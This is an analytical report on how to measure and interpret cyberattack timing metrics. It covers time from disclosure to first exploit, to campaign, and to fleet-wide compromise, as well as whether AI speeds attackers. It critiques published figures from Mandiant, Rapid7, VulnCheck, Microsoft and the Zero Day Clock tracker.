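# Timing Metrics for AI-Assisted Cyberattacks: First Exploit, Campaign and Fleet-Wide Compromise

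## The three timing metrics and what each one measures

Timing metrics for cyberattacks measure how long attackers take to use a software flaw against real computers after it becomes public. Security companies and government agencies have long used them to judge how quickly organisations must install updates. The metrics can also show whether AI is making attackers faster. If it is, some interval between the disclosure of a flaw and the damage it causes should shrink, and the metrics can show which one and by how much. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of zero-day attacks in 2025, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) expected attackers to use AI during 2026 to speed up reconnaissance, the discovery of flaws and the development of attack code.

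AI could shorten some stages of a cyberattack without shortening others. One attacker may use a flaw within days, while attacks take months to become common, and by then most machines may have the fix. Three metrics measure these developments separately: time-to-first-exploit, time-to-campaign and the compromise curve.

### Basic vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, such as run programs on somebody else's machine. A patch is a software update that removes the flaw. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. An exploit can exist without an attack, because researchers also write them, often as a "proof of concept" that shows the software's maker that the flaw is real. Exploitation in the wild begins when someone uses an exploit against real systems without their owners' permission.

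Most vulnerabilities that companies track have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, a public entry with a standard identifier, a description and at least one reference. The non-profit MITRE runs the list with sponsorship from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. A software maker or another authorised body can reserve an identifier months before publishing the record, so a CVE has both a reservation date and a publication date, and the record gives the public no details of the flaw until it is published.

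CISA and the company VulnCheck each keep a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires a flaw to have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of active exploitation and a clear remedy before the agency lists it. CISA counts failed attempts as exploitation, even attacks on honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract attackers), but not scanning or proof-of-concept code. The security company Rapid7's *2024 Attack Intelligence Report* (Condon, Fewer and Beek, 2024) used a stricter test from 2023 onwards, counting a flaw as exploited only if attackers had succeeded against a real production system. Organisations that use different tests can therefore give the same flaw different dates of first exploitation.

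In this report, zero-day exploitation begins on or before the day a flaw is publicly disclosed, and n-day exploitation begins after that day. According to RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the name refers to the number of days the software's maker has known about the flaw. Charrier and colleagues at Google instead call a vulnerability a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was public. If a company discloses a flaw on Monday, attackers first exploit it on Wednesday and the patch comes out on Friday, the flaw is a zero-day under Google's definition but an n-day under the one used here.

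### One flaw from disclosure to compromise

A hypothetical flaw makes the metrics easier to tell apart. The flaw's fleet is every machine that runs the affected software and that an attacker could reach.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software's maker releases a patch and the CVE record appears |
| 2 | A researcher publishes working exploit code |
| 5 | Someone attacks a real system for the first time |
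| 30 | Attacks grow into a campaign |
| 43 | Half of the fleet has installed the patch |
| 51 | Attackers have compromised one tenth of the fleet |

The order of events varies widely among real vulnerabilities. The sixth volume of Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* followed more than 18,000 CVEs from 2019 until the middle of 2020 and found evidence of exploitation for 473, or fewer than 3%. Only 16% of those 473 followed the most common order of events, and there were more than 100 different orders in all. For over half of the 473, exploit code was already available by the time the CVE record came out.

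Researchers have described a vulnerability's life as a series of dated events for more than 25 years. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) lists the events as birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, wide publicity, "scripting" (when someone automates the attack so that unskilled people can carry it out) and death. It treats the state of each computer, which can be hardened, vulnerable or compromised, separately from the life of the flaw. *Large-Scale Vulnerability Analysis* (Frei, May and colleagues, 2006) uses over 80,000 security advisories to work out discovery, disclosure, exploit and patch dates. *Modelling the Security Ecosystem* (Frei, Schatzmann and colleagues, 2009) defines each interval as the date of an event minus the date of disclosure, so events before disclosure get negative numbers.

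### Time-to-first-exploit

Time-to-first-exploit is a difference of two dates:

time-to-first-exploit = E − D

D is the day of the starting event, usually public disclosure, and E is the day of the first known exploitation in the wild. For the invented flaw, the interval is 5 − 0 = 5 days. For a zero-day, it is zero or negative. Sources often call this interval time-to-exploit, and some measure it from the patch, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing its starting event.

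The public exploit on day 2 does not end this interval. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) uses a separate symbol, X, for the first public exploit, and X − D is 2 days here. The distinction matters because 40% of the supposed exploitation dates in the paper's first measurement were dates on which somebody had published exploit code. Even a correctly labelled E is an upper bound on the date of first exploitation, since an earlier attack may have gone unseen.

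The first-exploit metric depends on a single event. One attack on day 5 gives the same value as ten thousand attacks that day, and later attacks don't change it. The metric is therefore useful for measuring how soon defenders face any danger, but it doesn't measure well how much danger they face.

### Time-to-campaign

Time-to-campaign has no settled definition. MITRE's *Campaign Schema*, part of a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour, describes a campaign as adversary activity over a specific period with shared characteristics and objectives. It sets no minimum size, so a spying operation against three embassies would qualify. *Exploitation*, a scale from the SSVC framework for deciding which flaws to fix first, runs from "none" through "public PoC" to "active", with no level above "active" for attacks on many targets.

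Rapid7 tries to separate mass attacks from small ones, but its test has changed. Before 2022 it classed any flaw that ransomware groups used as a "widespread threat". From 2023 it went by the number of known compromises rather than the number of known attackers, because a single group had become able to break into hundreds of organisations at once. Condon and colleagues do not say how many compromises are enough. They also complain that others use "mass exploitation" loosely, in some cases for attempts across the internet to use a public proof of concept that had no chance of working.

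The definition used here is the interval from disclosure until exploitation passes a stated threshold of sustained attacks on many targets. Let A(t) be the number of different organisations that attackers hit in the seven days up to day t. Then:

time-to-campaign = (first day on which A(t) reaches k and stays at or above k for w weeks) − D

Anyone who reports the figure has to state k and w. The number k ensures that the figure covers many targets, and w rules out a one-day burst. The invented flaw crosses its threshold on day 30, 25 days after the first attack.

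The choice of k affects how many vulnerabilities have a time-to-campaign at all. Kenna Security measured how many organisations detected attacks on each of its 473 exploited flaws within six months of publication. About 6% of the flaws reached one organisation in a hundred, while three quarters reached fewer than one in 11,000. With a threshold of one in a hundred, about 94% of these flaws would have no time-to-campaign in that period. They should be recorded as "not reached", because an average over the few flaws that reached the threshold would describe only the most widely attacked ones.

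The oldest of these studies shows that a campaign can begin well after the first attack. Arbaugh and colleagues traced intrusions through phf, a small program that came with popular web servers. Its discoverer disclosed the flaw in February 1996, and fixes followed within weeks. There were a few early intrusions. Someone released an attack script in June, but the number of intrusions didn't rise sharply until August, six months after disclosure. Intrusions continued until November 1998. The counts are unreliable because they come from victims who chose to report, but events followed the same order in the other two cases the researchers studied. They concluded that automation set off widespread intrusions and that disclosure was at most a secondary cause.

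The lag can also disappear. Condon and colleagues found that 23% of the widespread threats in their data came from planned zero-day attacks in which one adversary compromised dozens or hundreds of organisations at once. Frei and colleagues described the choice behind both patterns in 2009. Criminals with a secret exploit can use it quietly against a few valuable targets, or release it against a large population and accept that somebody will notice. They may also start quietly and switch to the large population when disclosure or a patch is imminent.

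### The compromise curve

Neither of these dates gives the number of machines that attackers end up controlling. The compromise curve does, as a share of the fleet:

C(t) = machines compromised at least once by day t ÷ machines in the fleet at disclosure

The count is cumulative and still includes compromised machines after they are cleaned up, so the curve can rise or go flat but never fall. Three numbers summarise the curve: the time to 10%, the time to 50% and the final level at which it flattens out. The invented flaw reaches 10% on day 51.

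The compromised share of the fleet will probably never reach 50%. Half of the fleet has the patch by day 43, when attackers hold less than a tenth of the machines. To reach 50%, they would need to compromise at least four out of every five machines still vulnerable on that day, while owners keep patching. If the share never reaches 50%, there is no time to 50%, and a report should say so. It should give the final level in any case, because an attack that quickly reaches 12% of the fleet and stops does less harm than one that slowly reaches 60%.

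Patch half-life measures defenders' speed as the time until half of the fleet has installed the fix. It summarises a wide distribution because, as Frei and colleagues point out, users install a patch on different dates. In the organisations that Kenna Security studied, defenders fixed half of the vulnerable machines in about one month and 80% in about five. At a constant half-life of one month, they would have reached 80% in about ten weeks, so the later fixes took much longer than the half-life alone suggests.

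The same study found that attackers reach 50% of their maximum spread in about two and a half months. Maximum spread is the number of organisations that eventually detected the exploit, however large or small, and the detections include attempts against products the target did not have. The figure therefore measures the pace of attacks and is not a point on a compromise curve, because it does not show what share of any fleet was compromised.

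The three metrics can now move separately. If the first attack on the hypothetical flaw came on day 1 and nothing else changed, time-to-first-exploit would drop from 5 days to 1, but the campaign would still begin on day 30 and the 10% mark would still fall on day 51. Starting the campaign on day 10 would matter far more because, with a steady patching half-life of 43 days, about 85% of the fleet would still be unpatched, compared with 62% on day 30.

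### Uplift

Uplift is the difference AI makes to an attacker's result, compared with what the same attacker would achieve without it. For a time it is a subtraction:

uplift = time without AI − time with AI

For the compromise curve, AI's effect is the difference on a stated day between C(t) with AI and C(t) without it, for the same attacker. "The same attacker" means one with the same skill, money, targets and other tools, because comparing a skilled group with AI to an unskilled one without it mostly measures skill.

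Uplift for one attacker may not show up in the metric that covers all attackers. Suppose the group behind the day-5 attack used AI and would otherwise have attacked on day 12. Its uplift is 7 days. But if a rival group without AI would have attacked on day 6, AI brought the first exploitation of this flaw forward by only one day.

A falling trend also doesn't establish uplift, because we don't know what would have happened without AI. The best-known trend comes from Mandiant, Google's security company. Its figure for average time-to-exploit fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and 5 days in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. Chatbots can have contributed little to the first drop, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* attributes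 the later drop both to zero-days having come to outnumber n-days by a wide margin and to attackers exploiting n-days sooner.

An average can fall without any attacker becoming faster if zero-days make up a larger share of cases. For example, if every zero-day counts as 0 days and every n-day takes 50, the average is 25 days when there are equal numbers of each. If zero-days rise to 70% of cases, the average falls to 15 days.

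Where attackers have sped up, causes other than AI could also explain it. Charrier and colleagues describe a shrinking gap between disclosure and widespread exploitation by several groups, and they link it to Chinese espionage operators who have become better at developing exploits and sharing them with one another. Short intervals also long predate modern AI. Frei and colleagues studied vulnerabilities from 2000 to 2007 that had an exploit in public archives, and found that 78% of the exploits were available by the day of disclosure. Some exploit writers had known of the flaw beforehand and others had worked quickly from the announcement, but the dates were accurate only to the day, so the researchers could not tell the two groups apart.

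## Dating first exploitation from public records

Time-to-first-exploit is the time between a flaw's public disclosure and its first exploitation, and both dates are hard to establish. Attackers rarely announce their first attack, and the disclosure date depends on which announcement one counts. Analysts therefore use substitutes, such as the date of a security advisory or the day CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. Figures with the same name can differ by months because they use different substitutes.

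Suppose a researcher discovered the hypothetical flaw 40 days before its patch and CVE record appeared on day 0. Exploit code was released on day 2, the first attack came on day 5, and CISA listed the flaw on day 12. The first attack came 5 days after disclosure but 45 days after discovery. Measuring from disclosure to the release of exploit code gives 2 days, and measuring from disclosure to CISA's listing gives 12.

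### Starting the clock

The date a flaw was discovered is the natural starting point for measuring how long people need to turn it into an attack, but public records seldom include it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of the Computer Incident Response Center Luxembourg, looked for discovery dates for 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities and found 362. All but one came from Red Hat, a Linux distributor, and were the dates Red Hat learned of the flaws. In 192 cases that date fell after public disclosure, so it cannot have been the true discovery date.

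Mandiant usually measures from the date a patch is released. Defenders cannot install a fix before then, but the release also helps attackers. Microsoft (2026) notes in a summary of its *Digital Defense Report* that a patch discloses the flaw, because attackers can study the fix to find it.

Vulnerabilities are often disclosed and patched on different days. Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan studied 60 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019 for Mandiant in *Think Fast* (2020). The patch came out on the day of disclosure in 59% of cases, and the average gap was about 9 days. One Windows flaw was disclosed in December 2018 but had no patch until May 2019. An attack in January 2019 would have come about one month after disclosure and four months before the patch.

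Public disclosure is the default here, but a disclosure date is only the date of some document, and software makers sometimes add new flaws to old advisories. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a 2026 vulnerability that seemed to have been disclosed in a 2024 advisory, which increased the measured time between disclosure and patch from 21 days to 744. Such late additions affected only 1% of their disclosure dates.

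CVE publication is the most convenient starting point because every published CVE record has a publication date, but that date can be later than the first public description of the flaw. If a researcher describes a flaw on Monday, an attack follows on Wednesday and the CVE record appears on Friday, the time-to-exploit is 2 days from disclosure but −2 days from CVE publication, which can make an n-day attack look like a zero-day.

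### Stopping the clock

The publication of exploit code is fairly easy to date because public archives record it. Unit 42's *State of Exploit Development* matched 11,079 exploits in one such archive, Exploit Database, to CVE identifiers. Of these, 14% were published before the patch and 23% within a week after it. Unit 42 calls the 14% zero-days, although the dates show when the code was published, not when it was first used in an attack.

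Estimates of this interval also vary widely between data sets. A 2020 study by Householder and colleagues found a median of 2 days to exploit publication and a mean of 91. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 610 days from disclosure to the first public exploit. Their figure covers only flaws with evidence of exploitation and only exploits that came after disclosure, and they could have missed earlier exploits published outside their sources.

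The date of the first observed attack best fits the definition of time-to-first-exploit, but it depends on who was watching and whether they published a date. Metrick and colleagues used the first reported exploitation with a specific date and warned that earlier attacks had probably gone unnoticed. In its 2023 analysis, Mandiant assumed the latest plausible date when a source gave only a vague period, so an attack reported in "Q2 2023" would count as 30 June even if it happened in April. Condon and colleagues at Rapid7 more accurately call their measure "time to known exploitation".

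A catalogue listing comes later still. If L is the listing date, then:

L − D = (E − D) + (L − E)

The first term on the right is the time-to-first-exploit. The second is the time people took to notice the attack, report it and add the flaw to the catalogue. Faster attackers will reduce the total, but so will faster cataloguing.

### What the published figures time

Mandiant's averages form the longest series. The average was 63 days for 2018–19, and SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* gives 44 days for 2020 to early 2021. It then fell to 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024 and an estimated −7 days for 2025.

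The recent averages include zero-days. According to Help Net Security, the 2023 figure covers exploitation "before or after a patch is released". *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a notice on Google's security forum, reports 97 zero-days and 41 n-days. The averages for 2024 and 2025 must also include zero-days because they are negative, which is possible only if some exploitation came before the patch. SoS-VO describes the 2021–22 average as covering exploitation before or after public disclosure, which implies that it includes zero-days too. However, the starting event in that description is public disclosure, whereas in Help Net Security's description of the 2023 figure it is the patch's release.

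It's unclear whether the 63-day average for 2018–19 includes zero-days. Most of the 60 flaws in Metrick and colleagues' study were zero-days, and attackers exploited the other 42%, about 25 flaws, only after the patch. Their article doesn't give the 63-day average, but it mentions two flaws with identifiers from 2010 and 2012 that were first seen exploited in 2019, many years after their patches.

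If each of those two flaws went six years, or about 2,190 days, without an attack, together they would contribute 73 days to the average of all 60 flaws, or 175 days to the average of the 25 n-days. Both figures exceed Mandiant's average of 63 days. If Mandiant calculated that average from this data set, it must have either left out extreme cases or offset them with zero-days whose exploitation began long before the patch. The drop from 63 days may therefore be partly due to a change of method, so the series is safer to quote from 2021 onwards.

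The growing share of zero-days explains only part of the later fall in the mean from 32 days to 5. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* puts that share at 61–62% in earlier years and 70% in 2023. If every zero-day counted as 0 days, n-days must have averaged about 84 days in 2021–22 to give the 32-day mean. With that same n-day average, the 2023 mix would have given a mean of 25 days. Faster exploitation of n-days probably contributed to the rest of the fall. Only two of the 2023 n-days went unexploited for more than six months, compared with at least a quarter in earlier years, although slow cases from 2023 may have come to light since. Zero-day attacks that began longer before the patch would also lower the mean.

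The mean of −7 days for 2025 can't establish that exploitation routinely begins before a patch exists, although Kutscher (2026) interprets it that way in *M-Trends 2026*. If attackers exploited nine flaws 3 days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean would also be −7. The 70% share of zero-days in 2023 is better evidence for Kutscher's conclusion.

Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to its listing by CISA, not to its first exploitation. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5. The means are more than five times the medians, so a minority of slow cases must be raising them substantially. The whole 3.5-day drop in the median could be due to CISA listing flaws sooner. Microsoft reports that CISA listed about 110 flaws between November 2025 and May 2026, most of them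 within a week of disclosure. That fits Rapid7's median but isn't independent evidence of faster attacks, because both figures depend on how quickly CISA lists flaws.

VulnCheck reports the share of known exploited vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE record was published, rather than the interval between the two dates. Extreme cases can't distort this share as they could a mean interval. But the share counts an attack a year before publication the same as one on the day itself, and it will rise if CVE records are published later. Because the denominator includes only exploited vulnerabilities, even a high share doesn't mean that attackers exploit many disclosed vulnerabilities.

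Microsoft's best-known figure for 2026 is a median of less than 24 hours from "discovery in the wild" to weaponisation. DIGIT's *Microsoft Reveals How Quickly AI Is Weaponising Vulnerabilities* (2026) contrasts it with the 30 to 60 days that organisations can take to fix critical flaws in systems exposed to the internet. "Discovery in the wild" could mean finding the flaw or first seeing attackers use it. "Weaponisation" normally means building a working exploit, not using it.

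The wording had shifted by November, when Frederick Humphries of Microsoft told the UN Security Council that the median was the time from discovering a weakness to "a working attack", according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft executive says AI is shortening response time to attacks* (2026). This sounds closer to a time-to-first-exploit than the original wording does. Microsoft puts the interval from disclosure to exploitation at "single-digit days", which is the figure to compare with Mandiant's. The company also reports a median of 5.3 hours from the start of a container (an isolated software environment) to the first exploit attempt against it. That measurement doesn't involve disclosure, so it shows how soon attackers reach a new target rather than how soon they exploit a new flaw.

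| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant: 5 days (2023), about −7 (2025) | Patch release | First reported exploitation | Mean |
| Rapid7: 8.5 days, then 5.0 | Publication | CISA listing | Median |
| VulnCheck: exploited by the day of publication | CVE publication | First evidence of exploitation | Share of exploited flaws |
| Microsoft: under 24 hours | "Discovery in the wild" | Weaponisation | Median |
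| Microsoft: "single-digit days" | Disclosure | Exploitation | Not stated |

### Tracing each date to its source

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tested how far public records alone can supply these dates. They combined CVE records, security advisories, several catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities and "sightings", which are individual reports of exploitation or exploit code. Their data, from 3 November 2026, covered 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They kept the source record for each date so that they could check the date later.

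A flaw often has several possible exploitation dates. The researchers take the earliest, because reports come after the events they describe. If r₁, r₂, …, rₙ are the dates of accurate reports, then:

true date of first exploitation ≤ min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

If a honeypot detects an attack on 3 March, a post mentions it on 5 March and CISA lists the flaw on 9 March, the rule selects 3 March. The first exploitation happened on or before that day. A single date that is too early will override any number of correct ones, so Bonhomme and Dulaunoy exclude dates they know to be inaccurate and ignore records about related flaws.

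The measured time from disclosure to exploitation is too long if the recorded exploitation date is late, and too short if the recorded disclosure date is late. Unless the size of each error is known, the overall error could go in either direction. The interval is therefore not an upper bound, even though the exploitation date used to calculate it is.

Same-day cases need a separate rule because many records give a day without a time. Some databases fill in midnight when only the day is known, so a timestamp of exactly midnight is treated as a whole day. If disclosure and exploitation are both dated 4 June, the interval could be anything from −1 to +1 day, and the order is unknown. Recording the interval as 0 would overstate its precision. The Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, counts same-day cases as zero-days, as does the definition used here. A zero-day share can therefore include attacks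 that came a few hours after disclosure.

For 3,756 of the flaws, the researchers had an exploitation date from before their cut-off. Most of the dates came from catalogues:

| Source of the earliest exploitation date | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Catalogue listing, or a sighting that copied one | 2,488 |
| First detection by a honeypot or a sinkhole (a server that receives redirected attack traffic) | 875 |
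| Telegram post that a language model classified as a report of exploitation | 343 |
| Other sightings | 50 |

Catalogue dates can also be later than first exploitation because maintainers often add old cases in bulk. CISA listed 287 flaws on 3 November 2021, the day its catalogue opened. The Shadowserver Foundation's honeypot feed gained 324 on 14 October 2023, when someone imported its history. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's own database took in 2,523 entries from a catalogue called Previdian on a single day in June 2026. They flagged any day on which at least 25 entries from one catalogue arrived, and 1,041 of their exploitation dates, or 28%, fell on such days. Exploitation of those flaws had begun earlier, often by years.

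Patches were harder to date. Only 590 of the 3,758 flaws (15.7%) had dated evidence of a patch, and Red Hat and Microsoft supplied 532 of those dates. Many of the other flaws also have fixes. For 821 of them, a public reference is labeled "patch" but has no date.

After the researchers removed bulk dates, 455 flaws had both an exploitation date and a patch date. The patch came first for 307, the exploitation evidence came first for 59, and the order was unknown for 89. Among the 59, the median gap was 7.6 days. For 50 of them, the exploitation date was a catalogue listing, and many of the patches were Red Hat's packages, which can come out months after the original developer's fix. The median therefore mostly measures the time from a listing to the first recorded fix, rather than the time attackers had before a fix arrived.

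The same data give a median of 298 days from disclosure to the first evidence of exploitation, for the 2,389 flaws where that evidence came after disclosure. Mandiant's mean for 2023 was much lower, at 5 days, but Mandiant counted only flaws disclosed in that year and included negative intervals. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's sample includes flaws that were many years old when a catalogue listed them.

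In the first measurement, 2,225 of 5,620 exploitation dates (40%) were mislabelled exploit publication dates, all from Exploit Database. The labelling scheme had no category for a proof of concept, so the collecting software stored each entry as an exploitation. Correcting the labels reduced the number of exploited flaws to 3,574 and the number "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. The median time from exploitation to a later patch fell from 39.5 days to 10.6.

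Previdian's data had a smaller error of the same kind. For 375 of its 3,302 entries, the listing date matched the CVE's publication time to the second, which suggests that it was filled in automatically. Accepting those dates would have raised the number of flaws exploited before disclosure from 69 to 157. A share such as VulnCheck's is especially sensitive to such errors because a shift of a few seconds can move a flaw across the cut-off.

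### What public records miss

Public records don't show when an undetected attack happened. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* is useful because it uses real data on zero-day vulnerabilities and their exploits. It examines how long they last, how often separate parties find the same flaw (the "collision rate") and how much labour it takes to write an exploit.

These measurements cover a period that disclosure-based metrics leave out. A group can hold an exploit and use it quietly before the flaw has a disclosure date or a known exploitation date. If somebody else later finds and reports the flaw, the first recorded attack may come from a different group. Disclosure-based metrics also omit labour time. A team that writes an exploit in one day and waits three weeks to use it leaves the same attack date as a team that works on it for three weeks.

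Later searches can recover some of the missing attacks. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched data from 11 million computers and found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure. Those attacks lasted 312 days on average and up to 30 months. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. That made attacks much easier to notice, so records that depend on chance detection tend to place first exploitation too close to disclosure.

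Even the counts of exploited zero-days for past years change. Paganini (2025), in *Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracked 75 actively exploited zero-day flaws*, reported Google's totals as 75 for 2024 and 98 for 2023. By March 2026, Charrier and colleagues put the totals at 78 and 100. These revisions are small, but they cover only exploitation that someone eventually found.

### A checklist for a published figure

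1. Find the exact starting event. If it is "discovery", ask who discovered what. If it is CVE publication, ask whether the flaw was already public.
2. Find the stopping event, and don't accept "weaponised" or "exploited" without a definition. Exploit code, an attempt against a honeypot and a successful break-in are different events.
3. Ask how many exploitation dates are really catalogue listings, and whether the analyst removed bulk imports.
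4. Check which flaws are in the sample. A set of flaws disclosed in one year will usually give shorter times than a catalogue with decades of old software in it.
5. See whether the figure includes zero-days, whether the cut-off is the patch or disclosure, and whether earlier attacks count as negative numbers or as 0.
6. Look for both the mean and the median, along with any rule for leaving out extreme cases. If only a mean is available, a few flaws may account for most of it.
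7. Check how the analyst treated same-day events and dates known only to the month or quarter.
8. When the figure is part of a trend, make sure that the definitions and sources stayed the same. The analyst should also give the date of the data, because later discoveries will change it.
9. Go back to the original wording. Journalists and even company executives sometimes change the starting or stopping event when they repeat a number.

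## Calculating a trend when recent cases have been watched for less time

Attackers have had eight years to start exploiting a flaw disclosed in 2018, but only weeks for one disclosed last month. If an analyst groups exploited flaws by year of disclosure and takes the median delay in each group, the newest groups contain only the quick cases, because the slow ones have not happened yet. This is called right truncation, and it makes exploitation look faster in recent years even when attackers' speed has not changed.

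The Zero Day Clock, a public tracker created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, understates recent delays because it has had less time to observe exploitation of recent flaws. Its figures are widely cited. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026), for example, cites its mean delay of nearly a year for 2021 and just over a day for 2026. The tracker also overstates delays for old flaws. Neither of the catalogues it uses existed before 2021, so flaws from earlier years often have exploitation dates that are far too late. Both errors make the trend steeper.

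### How the Zero Day Clock works

The project measures from the date a CVE appeared in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's copy of the CVE list with added detail. It includes only flaws listed in CISA's or VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, about 3,500 of the 235,000 CVEs published since 2018. According to Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, 74% of the exploitation dates come from VulnCheck's catalogue and 7% from CISA's. The other 19% come from XDB, VulnCheck's collection of public exploit code, and fill gaps in the data for flaws published before 2022.

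Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* lists five rules for cleaning the data:

1. Drop exploitation dates before 2010, which are database defaults.
2. Drop delays below −180 days.
3. Group flaws by the year in their CVE identifier, not by NVD publication date.
4. Record a delay of 0 when both dates fall on the same day and the exploitation date has no time.
5. Leave out years before 2018.

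The second rule is meant to remove CVEs assigned long after the event, but it also removes some real zero-day attacks. The attacks Bilge and Dumitraş found in 2012 lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, so the rule would discard an attack of average length.

The guide gives these results as of May 2026. The mean leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of delays.

| Year | Median (days) | Mean (days) | Zero-day share | Flaws |
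|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 | 830 | 19% | 273 |
| 2019 | 485 | 613 | 22% | 295 |
| 2020 | 231 | 487 | 23% | 359 |
| 2021 | 68 | 304 | 31% | 486 |
| 2022 | 68 | 263 | 34% | 450 |
| 2023 | 5.3 | 127 | 42% | 505 |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 53 | 48% | 620 |
| 2025 | 0 | 21 | 54% | 483 |
| 2026 | 0 | 2.4 | 68% | 44 |

The Zero Day Clock's figures for a given year change between snapshots. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* gives a 2021 median of 84 days, not 68. The 2026 mean was 2.4 days in May, and StackHawk (2026) later reported it as −23 hours. The method has changed too. In another, apparently older, description of the Clock, exploit code on GitHub counts as the end of the interval and negative delays are set to zero.

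### How unchanging delays produce a falling median

Suppose that delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of μ = 730 days and never change. Among flaws that attackers will eventually exploit, the share they have exploited by day t is:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/μ)

The true median is 506 days. But an analyst who looks T days after disclosure sees only the delays of T days or less. Among those cases, the share with a delay of at most m is F(m) ÷ F(T). The observed median is the m that makes this share one half:

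1 − e^(−m/μ) = ½ × (1 − e^(−T/μ))

Solving for m gives:

m = μ × ln[2 ÷ (1 + e^(−T/μ))]

After eight years, T/μ is 4, so the median is 730 × ln(2 ÷ 1.018), or about 493 days. Younger groups have much lower medians:

| Time since disclosure | Median among cases seen so far |
|---|---|
| 8 years | 493 days |
| 1 year | 160 days |
| 3 months | 44 days |

When T is short compared with μ, the formula is close to T/2. A group that analysts have watched for 90 days will have a median of roughly 45 days whether the true mean is two years or ten.

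The Clock's medians fall much further than this, but a plain exponential distribution leaves out zero-days. A more realistic mix has a share p of flaws that attackers exploit by the day of disclosure, with exponential delays for the rest. Zero-days enter the data at once, while slow n-days are missing from young groups, so the observed zero-day share rises as the observation time gets shorter:

observed zero-day share = p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × F(T)]

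Setting p to 13.5% and the mean delay of the other flaws to 2,600 days reproduces the Clock's row for 2018. The table below applies the same mix to later years, assuming every flaw came out on 1 July of its year and the analyst collected the data on 11 May 2026.

| Year | Clock's median | Median with unchanging delays | Clock's zero-day share | Share with unchanging delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
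| 2018 | 771 days | 770 days | 19% | 19% |
| 2021 | 68 days | 480 days | 31% | 24% |
| 2023 | 5.3 days | 240 days | 42% | 32% |
| 2024 | 0.5 days | 100 days | 48% | 40% |
| 2025 | 0 days | 0 days | 54% | 58% |

Right truncation could therefore account for the whole 2025 result, including the median of zero, even if no attacker became faster. It doesn't account for the 2023 median in this model, because those flaws had been public for almost three years. The mix is only an illustration, and late cataloguing probably inflated the 2018 delays it is based on. If the true delays were shorter, truncation would explain less of the fall and late cataloguing more.

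VulnCheck's own figures also suggest that slow cases are missing from the Clock's 2025 data. VulnCheck's *Exploitation Timelines* groups flaws by the year they entered its catalogue, so a flaw from 2019 that attackers first used in 2025 counts towards 2025. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses this grouping and puts the zero-day share for 2025 at 28.96%, against the Clock's 54%. The numbers of zero-days are almost the same, 256 for VulnCheck and about 261 for the Clock, but VulnCheck divides by 884 flaws of all ages, while the Clock divides by the 483 flaws with 2025 identifiers that attackers were already known to have exploited.

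VulnCheck's grouping avoids right truncation but is sensitive to the number of new CVEs. When that number jumps, recent flaws make up more of what attackers can choose from, so the typical delay falls even if attackers exploit each flaw at the same pace as before.

### Why old flaws look slow

Suppose a flaw was disclosed on 1 July 2018, attackers first used it ten days later, and CISA listed it when its catalogue opened on 3 November 2021. The delay from disclosure to listing is 1,221 days. The same calculation for a similar flaw from 2023 might give 15 days, because by then CISA was adding flaws as reports came in.

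The XDB dates probably reduce this error, as intended, but they record when exploit code was published, not when an attack happened. The early part of the series mixes catalogue dates with exploit-code dates, while the later part relies on catalogues. Some of the drop around 2021 and 2022 could come from this change of source.

### Martin's criticisms

Brian Martin, who works on the commercial vulnerability database VulnDB and blogs as Jericho, published a detailed critique of the Clock in March 2026. He likes the idea but thinks the Clock's chart shows "more of a data skew than anything else".

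Part of the complaint is that the site defined the interval inconsistently. On the front page, it ran from CVE disclosure to confirmed exploitation, while on another page it ran from public disclosure to the availability of an exploit. Martin points out that these are four different dates. The site also didn't define the label "weaponized exploits" on its main chart.

The disclosure dates are a more serious problem. A CVE record doesn't state when a flaw first became public, and the record may be published years later. Martin's extreme example is CVE-1999-0145, a flaw in the mail program Sendmail disclosed in 1983. Such delays can make n-days look like zero-days. Martin counted 89 zero-days for 2024 in VulnDB, compared with 320 on the Clock.

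Martin also argues that the early years are unreliable because almost nobody kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018. Security products had largely stopped tying their attack signatures to individual CVEs, so people had to match old attacks to flaws afterwards. Martin dates CISA's catalogue to October 2022, almost a year too late, but the argument holds with the correct date.

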